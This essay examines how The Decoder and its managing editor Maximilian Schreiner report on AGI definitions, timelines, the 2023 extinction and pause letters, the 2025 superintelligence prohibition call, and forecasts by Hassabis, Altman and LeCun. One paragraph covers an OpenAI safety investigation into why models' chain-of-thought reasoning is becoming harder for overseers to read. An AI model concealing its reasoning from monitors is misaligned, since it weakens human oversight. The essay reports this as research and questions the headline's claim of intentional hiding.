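# Maximilian Schreiner and The Decoder on AGI claims, timelines and existential risk

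## Schreiner's work at The Decoder and his own commentary

Maximilian Schreiner is the managing editor of The Decoder, an online AI news publication in Germany. He has a background in philosophy and, according to his author page there, has reported on AI for close to a decade. He also contributes to heise KI PRO, a service that explains AI to professionals in the German-speaking countries. Much of his coverage is ordinary technology news, such as chips, company finances and speech software. He has also written some of The Decoder's reports on the long public argument over whether AI will soon match human minds and whether that would end in disaster.

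Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks humans can. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all of those tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive.

People define AGI differently, so a forecast can come true under one definition and not under another. Journalists commonly define it as a system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task, as in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has traditionally used the term for a system that works largely on its own and does better than people "at most economically valuable work", Time reported. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), from the German expert network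 Plattform Lernende Systeme, found definitions ranging from functional intelligence to conscious experience. A machine that outperformed humans at most paid work but had no conscious experience would meet OpenAI's definition and fail the strictest of the others. Definitions of "superintelligence" vary just as much. It can mean outperforming people at nearly everything, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a much lower standard when he told Die Welt that AI making scientific discoveries beyond unaided humans would "start to feel like" superintelligence, as Fortune (2025) reported.

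### The site and its two formats

On The Decoder's *About us* page, the editors promise factual reporting on what matters in AI "rather than chasing the latest hype cycle". An older version of the page was blunter: "We don't chase hype." The slogan "AI News Without the Hype – Curated by Humans" appears under many articles. Hype here means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence. Advertisements, sponsored posts and readers' contributions fund the site. Its publisher, Deep Content, has belonged to the technology publisher heise medien since January 2024.

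The Decoder publishes news mainly in two forms. Short items run to a few paragraphs and usually pass on one announcement or one other outlet's story. For instance, an item labelled "Short" on an older author page relays a Forbes report that the startup Cognition was negotiating a funding round. Longer articles have subheadings and background, and often centre on a research paper or a dispute. In The Decoder's *Happy holidays from our team* (2025), a note signed "Matthias, Max & Jonathan", the editors counted more than 1,700 articles that year, between four and five a day.

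### Who wrote what

Current copies of The Decoder's articles often don't name the author. Older copies end with a short note about the writer, and these notes are the main evidence of authorship. For example, the current copy of *Stochastic parrot or world model?*, an analysis of what language models learn, ends with the site's slogan and a subscription offer. The older copy has the same text but ends with a line introducing "Max", the managing editor with a background in philosophy. An earlier version of the site's *Maximilian Schreiner* page has the same line word for word under his full name, so "Max" can safely be identified as Schreiner.

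Notes on "Max" also appear under The Decoder's report on the extinction statement of May 2023, a one-sentence warning that leading AI executives and scientists signed, and under its later report on Altman's forecast of superintelligence. Many of the site's best-known pieces on AGI and catastrophe, however, are not by Schreiner. The report on the pause letter, the March 2023 call to stop training the most powerful systems for six months, ends with a note on "Matthias", who is Matthias Bastian, the site's co-founder and publisher. Bastian also wrote the reports on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and on the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. The evidence that he wrote the May 2026 comparison of the AI researchers Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun is thinner, since only an aggregator names him as its author.

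Under The Decoder's *Review and ethics guidelines*, AI sometimes writes the first draft of an article, an editor reworks it, and the person named on the article is responsible for all of it. Schreiner therefore stands behind the judgements in articles he signs, but a single adjective is poor evidence of what he thinks because he may not have chosen it.

### Thinking or faking it

On his author page, Schreiner says the question behind his work is whether machines really think or are "just getting better at faking it". In older versions, he asked whether machines think "or just pretend to". With the newer wording, he concedes that their performance keeps improving, which is why the question is hard. Results should improve whether machines are learning to think or learning to fake it, so improvement does little to show which is happening.

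Faking need not involve any deceit. Machine-learning systems have often solved a problem by a route that their builders did not intend. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (*LLMs and World Models, Part 1*) 

has a stark example from medicine. Researchers trained a neural network to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, and it did well on the kind of photograph it had trained on. Then they noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. The network had picked up a habit of the people taking the photographs, and its score gave no hint of this.

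Tests of language models have a related weakness. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) ask whether beating a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, demonstrates reasoning. Scores rise because models improve, but probably also because test material ends up in the training data. Once scores approach the maximum, researchers write a harder test and the cycle repeats.

Ability is still some evidence, because a shortcut that works on one sort of photograph tends to fail on another, so success across many unfamiliar tasks makes it less likely that a system is relying on shortcuts. Some philosophers would go further. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disputes a Nature commentary's claim that language models show enough breadth and depth, by the standard we apply to people, for AGI to have already arrived. He traces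 the claim to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role, whatever it is made of. But most functionalists care about the roles that states play inside a system as well as about its outputs, and good answers alone don't reveal those roles. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore examine both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

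### What Schreiner has concluded

The Decoder's guidelines require every opinion piece to be labelled "commentary". Pieces by Schreiner with that label are hard to find, and there may be none. His judgements therefore have to be taken from his signed reports and analyses, and there are few of those on AGI, reasoning or risk.

His fullest piece is the parrot analysis, which he wrote soon after ChatGPT's release. It takes up the dispute over whether a language model is a "stochastic parrot", repeating surface patterns in text, or has a world model, an internal representation of whatever produces the text. Schreiner begins on the sceptical side, writing that impressive abilities quickly lead people to overestimate systems like ChatGPT, and that the systems' absurd miscalculations and invented facts show that they lack logical reasoning and a physically grounded model of the world.

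He then describes an experiment that favours the other side. In *Emergent World Representations*, researchers at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University trained a small GPT model on the board game Othello. As The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* explains, the model received only lists of moves such as E3, D3, C4, with no board and no rules. After training, its error rate in predicting legal moves was 0.01 percent, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained model.

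Schreiner retells the researchers' thought experiment to show why ability alone isn't enough. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves and, after many games, begins calling out legal moves itself. It may have learned which moves tend to follow which, or it may be keeping track of the board, and watching it play doesn't settle the question. Then someone finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

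The researchers first trained 64 small networks, called probes, one for each square of the board, to identify from the model's internal activity whether that square was black, white or empty. The error rate fell to 1.7 percent, which showed that the model contained information about the board. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers then altered its internal representation of the board, and the predicted moves changed to match.

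If the results hold in large language models, Schreiner writes, we should probably place them "at least somewhere between stochastic parrots and real crows". He also notes how hard it is to get from a game board to natural language, and his condition has been met only in part. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. Models that had already learned from ordinary text did not consistently do better than those that had not, according to The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models*, a report with no author shown. Yuan and Søgaard's findings are good evidence that the Othello result was not a quirk of one small model, but they are still limited to Othello. A model of a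 board also falls well short of thought, since chess programs have had one for decades because programmers built it in.

Schreiner adds much less commentary in his report on Altman's forecast. Altman wrote in a blog post for OpenAI's tenth anniversary that the company will likely build superintelligence within ten years. Schreiner attributes the claim to him and offers no evidence for or against it. His only judgment is that Altman's future is "somewhat paradoxical", since daily life stays much the same while machines reach powers that are hard to imagine today. He doesn't say whether he finds ten years plausible. The critics he cites, the former OpenAI executives Miles Brundage and Jan Leike, objected to the company's restructuring, not its timeline.

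A third case, from November 2026, bears on risk. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" to check what a model is doing. Schreiner's author page lists his article on an investigation by OpenAI's safety team into why that reasoning is becoming harder to oversee. The team traced the change to four training steps, including choices of architecture and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to the summary, the loss of transparency "is not a law of nature" and partly reflects trade-offs over capability and cost. If so, developers could choose differently, but they would have to accept less capability or higher costs. The headline describes models as "hiding their thoughts", which suggests an intention that the summary doesn't support.

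His other outlets add little evidence of his own views. PodcastAI lists *DEEP MINDS* as a German podcast in which "Max and Matthias", almost certainly Schreiner and Bastian, interview experts. The listed episodes, from late 2022 to August 2023, cover regulation, the military, robotics and the German AI industry, and a host's questions are weak evidence of his opinions anyway. No signed heise article has surfaced in which he assesses a claim about AGI. His choice of stories doesn't show his views either, since an editor who reports a forecast may think it right, wrong or merely newsworthy.

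### Three ways to handle hype

The easiest way for a reporter to guard against hype is to make clear who is making each claim. Schreiner does this throughout the Altman report, even when he describes releasing early versions of AI as a method Altman "claims has become the industry standard". Attribution keeps the report accurate even if the forecast fails, but it doesn't help readers decide whether to believe the forecast, and a bold claim from a famous executive can spread just as far with his name attached.

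A reporter can also present opposing views alongside a claim. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, a 2022 article with no author shown, does this with scaling, the practice of improving models with more computing power, data and parameters. Nando de Freitas of the AI company DeepMind had declared "The game is over" and said that what remained was to make models bigger and better. The article also includes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the approach short-sighted, and LeCun, who thought scaling was necessary but insufficient. Readers learn that experts disagree and roughly where, but not who is right, and placing two quotations side by side can make a lopsided dispute look even.

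Testing a claim against evidence takes the most work. The parrot analysis is Schreiner's clearest example, because the experiment he describes could have come out the other way. The probes might have found no board, or changing the board might not have affected the moves. He sometimes does this on a smaller scale in short items. When he reported in November 2026 that Meta's AI agent could phone businesses for its users, he added that many businesses hang up once they notice an AI on the line, and that Meta had temporarily tested human operators as a result. A forecast about the next ten years can't be checked this way on the day it is published, but a reporter can still ask what the forecaster means by superintelligence, what he predicted earlier and what would count against this prediction.

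## The open letters of 2023 and their successor

An extinction warning is even harder to check on the day it appears than a ten-year forecast, so readers depend heavily on the context a reporter provides. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, collected signatures for the one-sentence extinction statement of 30 May 2023. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the first day, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) for the New York Times.

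### What Schreiner took over and what he added

Schreiner's report in The Decoder appeared the same day, and much of it comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He reproduced its eleven-bullet list of notable signatories almost word for word. The list runs from the heads of three leading laboratories (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) through textbook authors and winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, to a former president of Estonia. Schreiner quoted and attributed the center's boast of a "historic coalition", but he gave no source for the list, so readers couldn't tell that the organisers had decided who was notable.

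Schreiner also left out a good deal of the release, including a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, a comparison of the moment to the early days of atomic energy, and quotes from J. Robert Oppenheimer and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks. The article is more sober without the poll and Oppenheimer, since neither is evidence that AI could kill everyone.

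Schreiner quotes Charlotte Siegmann, whom the release doesn't mention, on the reasons to worry. Siegmann, co-founder of KIRA, a think tank that studies AI risks, concedes that talk of AI ending humanity "can feel like science fiction". She then lists abuse, competition, ignorance, carelessness and the unsolved problem of controlling AI systems. This is more a list than an argument. People are careless with every technology, and she doesn't explain in the quotation how carelessness would lead to extinction. Roose noticed a similar gap in the wider debate, where researchers who expect AI to disrupt whole societies "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". For the missing steps, Schreiner points to a podcast in which Connor Leahy, a signatory who runs the AI company Conjecture, "explains in detail why AI poses an existential risk". That wording implies that the disputed point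 is settled, though it may just be loose phrasing.

His most useful addition is about the people who didn't sign. The release notes only that leaders from Meta were missing. Schreiner put the absence in a subheading and named Yann LeCun, Meta's AI chief, who had shared a Turing Award with the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He added that Meta had an open-source policy and had built the powerful LLaMA models, hinting at a commercial motive without asserting one. He also noticed that Gary Marcus hadn't signed, even though he had just testified in the US Senate in favour of more regulation.

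Schreiner gave no reasons for any of these absences. Marcus gave his about a week later in an interview, which Hürriyet Daily News published as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. He was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete. He worried more that companies were building systems they couldn't control well, which he thought risky but maybe not "literally existential". So someone could want strict regulation and still think the statement focused on the wrong danger, but Schreiner's readers would have had to guess that.

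### A demand for action and a statement of priority

Marcus had signed the pause letter two months earlier. Altman had not, but he did sign the extinction statement. Their choices make sense because the two texts are very different requests.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, published the pause letter in March 2023. As Bastian reported in The Decoder, the institute wanted all AI laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Bastian counted 1,125 signatories when he wrote, including Elon Musk, Bengio and three DeepMind researchers, but nobody from OpenAI. That count was unreliable because the letter had leaked early and someone had maliciously added false names,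 as the institute admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatories.

Bastian thought the letter was aimed mainly at Microsoft and OpenAI, which had put language models into search engines and office software within weeks. The full text, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), partly supports him. It uses OpenAI's model as the threshold for the pause. OpenAI had also written that independent review before training might be important "at some point", and the institute replied, "That point is now." But the letter never mentions Microsoft, and the pause would have applied to training new models. The institute said in its FAQs that products already on the market could stay there, so a pause would not have affected the rapid rollout that Bastian took to be the target.

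Bastian also left out the institute's call for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories didn't pause quickly. He mentions legislators only in connection with monitoring and tracking AI systems, so the pause reads in his report as an appeal to the companies' goodwill.

With that clause restored, the letter specifies who should stop, what they should stop doing, for how long, and who should compel them if they refuse. "More powerful than GPT-4" is vague, but the institute suggested in its FAQs that a limit on the computation used in training could serve as the test. Outsiders could then check whether a laboratory had complied. The extinction statement doesn't ask anyone to do anything, so a chief executive could sign it and then approve a bigger training run without breaking any commitment.

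The organisers deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. Hendrycks told Roose that they had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a menu dilutes the message. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the sentence was meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. If that was the aim, the signatories were the main news, and Schreiner had good reason to give them so much space.

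The laboratory heads had their own reasons for signing the extinction statement, which required very little of them. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Meyer recalled in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), his Fortune newsletter. Meyer observed that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, but it did drop the call for a pause. He thought its lack of detail had probably attracted people like Altman, because it left their options open. The Future of Life Institute was more charitable, suggesting in its FAQs that the laboratories would themselves like a pause but feared falling behind competitors.

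Altman did support some concrete measures that same month. According to Roose, he backed government licences for makers of the largest models and an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Those proposals went well beyond the statement, though a licence, unlike a pause, would let a company keep training.

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the sentence, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had signed because he would put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". The headlines surprised him. Schreiner's opening line, about taking extreme AI risks as seriously as nuclear war, is close to what Schneier thought he was signing. One careless reader among 350 doesn't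 discredit the list, but his case shows that a signature is weaker evidence of what an expert believes than it first appears.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of both texts mainly objected that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does and flatters the companies responsible. Meyer worried more about propaganda, bias and a slow corrosion of society like the one he blamed on social media, and he thought the extinction statement talked up the technology's power. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and listed neglected harms, including exploited labour, stolen data and climate damage from computing. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023)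 quoted Natasha Lomas, who remarked that the same executives were much less keen to get together to discuss the damage their tools were doing now.

Critics had said much the same about the pause letter. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian of existential risk, complained in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that the letter ignored the harm OpenAI had already caused. The article also cited reports of poverty-level pay for Kenyan contractors who screened graphic material for ChatGPT. The letter does mention some ordinary harms, in questions about whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda or automate away all the jobs, but it gives no examples of people AI has already hurt.

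The charge of flattery is that warning that a product might end the world makes it seem extraordinarily powerful to investors and customers, which benefits the company selling it. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, compared the signatories to someone shouting "hold me back!" and called it a form of bluffing. Goudarzi (2023), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why companies kept improving a technology they gravely feared. These are fair questions for Altman and Amodei, but they have much less force against Bengio, a university professor, or Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. Even Rushkoff allowed that most of the signatories meant well, and a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

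The signatories and organisers replied that people can work on both kinds of risk. Hendrycks, quoted in the same Popular Science article as Baker, thought it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. The Future of Life Institute named discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage in its FAQs and called the challenges "not mutually exclusive". Meyer asked Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner who had signed the statement, whether it might draw attention away from his own cause. McKibben said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped the world might address one of these challenges in time.

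But the objection is about where attention goes, so the signatories' good intentions don't quite answer it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) have since tested part of the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained the larger worry. The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on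 a ten-point scale. The result just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

Five headlines are limited exposure to such warnings, and members of the public don't set research budgets or draft laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open how the warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. Showing that alarm and investment rose together would not be enough to establish an effect there. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for that pattern, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush of development then caused the alarm. Extinction talk seems to do little or nothing to make ordinary people care less about present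 harms, but whether it distracts governments is still an open question.

Neither of The Decoder's two reports from 2023 included the objection. Bastian quoted no critic of the pause letter, and Marcus, whom he called a critic of language models, appears only as a signatory. Schreiner quoted no critic either, though he passed on the center's reply to the objection, an assurance that AI's present harms need attention too. He may have finished before the day's reactions came in, but critics had been making the argument since March. A sentence from Torres or from the linguist Emily Bender, who had attacked the pause letter on these grounds, would have been enough to present it.

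### The 2025 statement and the verdict on 2023

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in", as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported. The prohibition has no set end date, whereas the institute's earlier pause letter had asked for a pause of at least six months.

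In The Decoder, Bastian reported more than 1,000 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan. He didn't mention Steve Bannon or Glenn Beck, two conservative media figures whom the institute featured prominently to show its political range. The institute's announcement is preserved in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Neither Bastian nor Hardin lists the head of a leading AI laboratory among the notable names, which is unsurprising because the text would stop the laboratories from building what they are trying to build.

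Bastian quoted one signatory, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, as saying that the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a call to require adequate safety measures. In the full quotation, which Hardin gives, Russell adds that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. Russell puts the burden of proof on developers. Under a usual moratorium, everyone stops for a set time, whereas here developers could go ahead as soon as they had met the conditions. But the statement uses the word "prohibition", and Russell's description fits only the first condition. Public buy-in isn't a safety measure, so a system that every scientist thought safe would still be prohibited if the public didn't want it. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree, in a field that Bastian describes as deeply divided.

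He gave the critics more space than in 2023. He wrote that some people in the field see the warnings as "exaggerated or even strategic", and he reported LeCun's complaint that Amodei was "intellectually dishonest" to warn about AGI while building it. This covers the critics' suspicion about motives, but he still left out the argument about neglected present harms.

Bastian also wrote that the pause letter made headlines and started a debate but "had no impact on the pace of the industry". The pause never happened. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) six months after the letter that executives hadn't halted their work because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He also said he had never expected the letter to stop them. Semafor likewise reported that Silicon Valley had not heeded the call.

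"No impact on the pace" is a stronger claim than "no pause", because it requires a guess about how fast the companies would have moved without the letter. The letter might have made one of them slightly more cautious, or its publicity might have brought in more investment, and either effect would be hard to see from outside. The organisers also wanted to build political will. They wrote in their FAQs that UNESCO had used the letter to press governments on its AI ethics principles, although that is their own account of their success. Bastian's verdict reasonably summarises what the companies did, but it doesn't cover the political effects.

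The call for a prohibition had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it, and the Future of Life Institute listed about 134,000 in 2026. As of early December 2026, no government has enacted a prohibition. According to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials called in September 2026 for talks on a legally binding instrument covering autonomous weapons, not superintelligence.

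## Forecasts of AGI from Hassabis, Altman and LeCun

A prohibition on superintelligence is more urgent if someone could build it by 2030 than if it is fifty years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both given dates, while Yann LeCun thinks the industry's main method will never produce it. The Decoder has covered all three, but little of that coverage is demonstrably Schreiner's. He signed the report on Altman's ten-year forecast and another on LeCun's case against language models. The site's reports on Hassabis show no author, though the one from May 2026 is probably Bastian's.

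### Hassabis and the year 2030

Hassabis maintains that his forecast has barely moved. In April 2026 he told the 20VC podcast that there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. He recalled that his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had estimated in 2010 that it would take twenty years. "I think we're pretty much on track," he said, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. The two forecasts roughly agree, since Legg's implies AGI around 2030 and Hassabis's by April 2031.

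Hassabis made several other forecasts in between. *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) quoted his remarks at a Wall Street Journal conference. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* reported his remarks in London in early 2025. Fortune (2026) covered his appearance at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and Axios interviewed him in May 2026 for *DeepMind CEO*.

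| When | Who | Forecast | Calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Legg | twenty years | 2030 | The Decoder |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | about 2026 to 2033 | Bove |
| Early 2025 | Hassabis | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | The Decoder |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | 50% chance "within the decade" | by 2030 or by 2036 | Fortune |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | "very good chance" within five years | by 2031 | The Decoder |
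| May 2026 | Hassabis | around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 to 2030 | Axios |

The year 2030 fits all of these forecasts, which is a point in Hassabis's favour. The ranges have changed a good deal, though, with the latest year he allowed for moving from 2033 to 2035 and then to 2031. Only the Davos forecast includes a numerical probability, and its timeframe is ambiguous, since "within the decade" could mean before this decade ends or within ten years. The Decoder's April 2026 statement that the assessment "hasn't changed since 2010" is too strong, because the 2010 estimate was Legg's and the site had reported a year earlier that Hassabis allowed for 2035.

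Still, Hassabis's deadline for AGI has moved closer. Had he kept saying "five to ten years", his forecast in April 2026 would have been 2031 to 2036. He instead cut the ten years to five, so people will be able to check by the early 2030s whether he was right.

Hassabis's language changed more than his dates did. At the end of his keynote at Google's developer conference in May 2026, he said that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines irreversibly surpass human abilities. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* predicted that the words would end up in the history books "no matter how things play out". Hassabis then told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. A month before the keynote, he had called AI "a bit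 overhyped" for the present and the coming year but underappreciated over ten years. He has held both views since at least August 2024, but the May headline conveyed only the second.

### What Hassabis thinks is missing

Hassabis defines AGI as a system that exhibits "all the complicated capabilities that humans can", so his forecast depends on how quickly researchers add the ones AI still lacks. In early 2025 he stressed the ability to deal with the physical world. DeepMind had built systems that could plan in closed settings such as the board game Go, but nobody had worked out how best to combine that planning with world models so that it worked in real situations.

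By April 2026 his list was continuous learning (learning that goes on after training ends), long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency. He called current systems "jagged intelligences" because they can do something remarkable and then fail at something basic when the user rephrases the question. He said scaling still helped, but somewhat less than it had at first. In Davos he had guessed that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", which is optimistic given the four items on his list, unless one breakthrough would supply several of them.

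Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads work on Google's Gemini models, gave a similar account in May 2026. He said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thought they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. His first remark matters for reading the table above, because if experts raise their standard for AGI as systems improve, a forecast can stay at 2030 while the thing it predicts changes.

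### The argument over "general"

LeCun started the dispute of December 2025 on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, where he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. One of his examples was chess, where "we suck at it" because playing well means searching an enormous tree of possible moves and people don't have the memory for that. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still can't do what any cat can.

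In an earlier talk at Columbia University, he had offered a reason for the illusion. He said people can think only of problems their minds can imagine, Columbia Engineering reported. People don't notice the problems their minds can't frame, so they overestimate how much their minds cover.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, and connected this to the no-free-lunch theorem, which says roughly that no learning method beats any other when you average over all possible problems. But he called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is general in this sense, and Hassabis considers brains and today's large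 AI models approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, as well as 747s.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree mostly about the meaning of "general". LeCun uses it to mean something like good at every kind of problem, and Hassabis agrees that no brain is. Hassabis means able to learn anything in principle. Human weakness at chess doesn't count against that, since a person with unlimited time and paper could search the whole game tree. But his standard is very easy to meet. An ordinary laptop is an approximate Turing machine, so being one is little evidence of what a system will learn by 2030.

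LeCun and Hassabis agree on more of the facts than their insults suggest. LeCun believes that machines can reach human-level intelligence. He called people who expect AGI "in a year or two" delusional, but Hassabis isn't one of them, and said in Davos that AGI wouldn't come from models built exactly like today's. They disagree about whether language models are the wrong approach or are close to AGI and missing only a component or two.

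The Decoder nevertheless ends its report by siding with DeepMind: "Historically, betting against Deepmind hasn't paid off." It gives no examples of such bets. DeepMind's record is impressive, and includes predicted structures for nearly every protein known to science. Hassabis's 2023 prediction of "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" has also held up well. But although researchers can check a predicted protein structure against the real one, they have no agreed way to recognise AGI, and even DeepMind's founders use different standards. The same report cites Legg's forecast that "minimal AGI", meaning agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. Such agents could still fall well short of Hassabis's definition.

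LeCun also pointed to history, recalling that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in the 1960s that a computer would be the best chess player within ten years. It took longer than that. DeepMind's record is a good reason to take its forecasts seriously, but it doesn't show whether human intelligence is general.

### LeCun's case against language models

Schreiner gave the fullest account of LeCun's position in his report for The Decoder on a debate between LeCun and Adam Brown, a physicist and DeepMind researcher. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Since its vocabulary is finite, the model can assign a probability to every possible next token. LeCun argued that this doesn't work for video, because the world can continue in infinitely many ways. He said researchers have spent twenty years trying to predict video pixel by pixel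 without producing a system that understands physics.

He instead wants to use architectures such as JEPA, which reduce a scene to an abstract description and predict only how that description will change. People plan in much the same way, without working out every muscle movement in advance. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported, LeCun said a system that can predict the world after it acts "can use that for planning".

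LeCun also compared a language model with a child. A model might train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the largest models train on. Children learn within months that objects fall and still exist when hidden, but no robot can clear a dinner table.

The figures in Schreiner's report don't quite match. At the 20 megabytes per second he gives for the optic nerve, a child would take in 10^14 bytes in about 58 days. Four years of waking life would be around 10^15 bytes, ten times his total. This matters because the report presents the comparison as proof that AI is "massively" less efficient than a brain. The totals don't show that if the child has seen as much data as the model, or ten times more. They fit better with LeCun's other point, that sight teaches things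 that text doesn't. How fast infants learn is better evidence of efficiency, since they pick up basic physics in a fraction of those four years.

Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, where a simple rule produced enormous complexity over time. He said models could solve Math Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and seemed to have developed internal pathways for mathematics that nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off. His point about internal pathways resembles the Othello result in Schreiner's earlier parrot analysis, where a model trained only on moves had built a representation of the board, but Schreiner didn't make the connection.

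Schreiner let both men explain their views and attributed nearly everything to them. The exception is his opening sentence, which says LeCun explains "why" language models "represent a dead end", as though that were established. He had used the same construction in 2023 for Connor Leahy on existential risk. Leahy and LeCun disagree about that risk, so this looks like loose phrasing rather than bias. By contrast, The Decoder's unsigned report *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* questioned a statement by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that his company had "definitively answered" the question and that GPT models would reach AGI. It called this "a bold claim" and pointed out that he was declaring an open research question closed.

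### Altman's moving target

Altman's forecasts are harder to compare because he keeps changing what he is forecasting. In a late 2024 essay, he wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days", which means between 2030 and 2035 if "a few thousand" is 2,000 to 4,000. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", as TIME reported. At about the same time, he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In the same interview he called AGI "a very sloppy term", and a month earlier he had guessed that it would "matter much less" than people thought.

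The blog post helped set off rumours. Fortune (2025) described fans reading hints from OpenAI employees as signs that the company had already built AGI. Altman told his followers on X to "pls chill and cut your expectations 100x", two weeks after announcing that the company was turning its attention to superintelligence.

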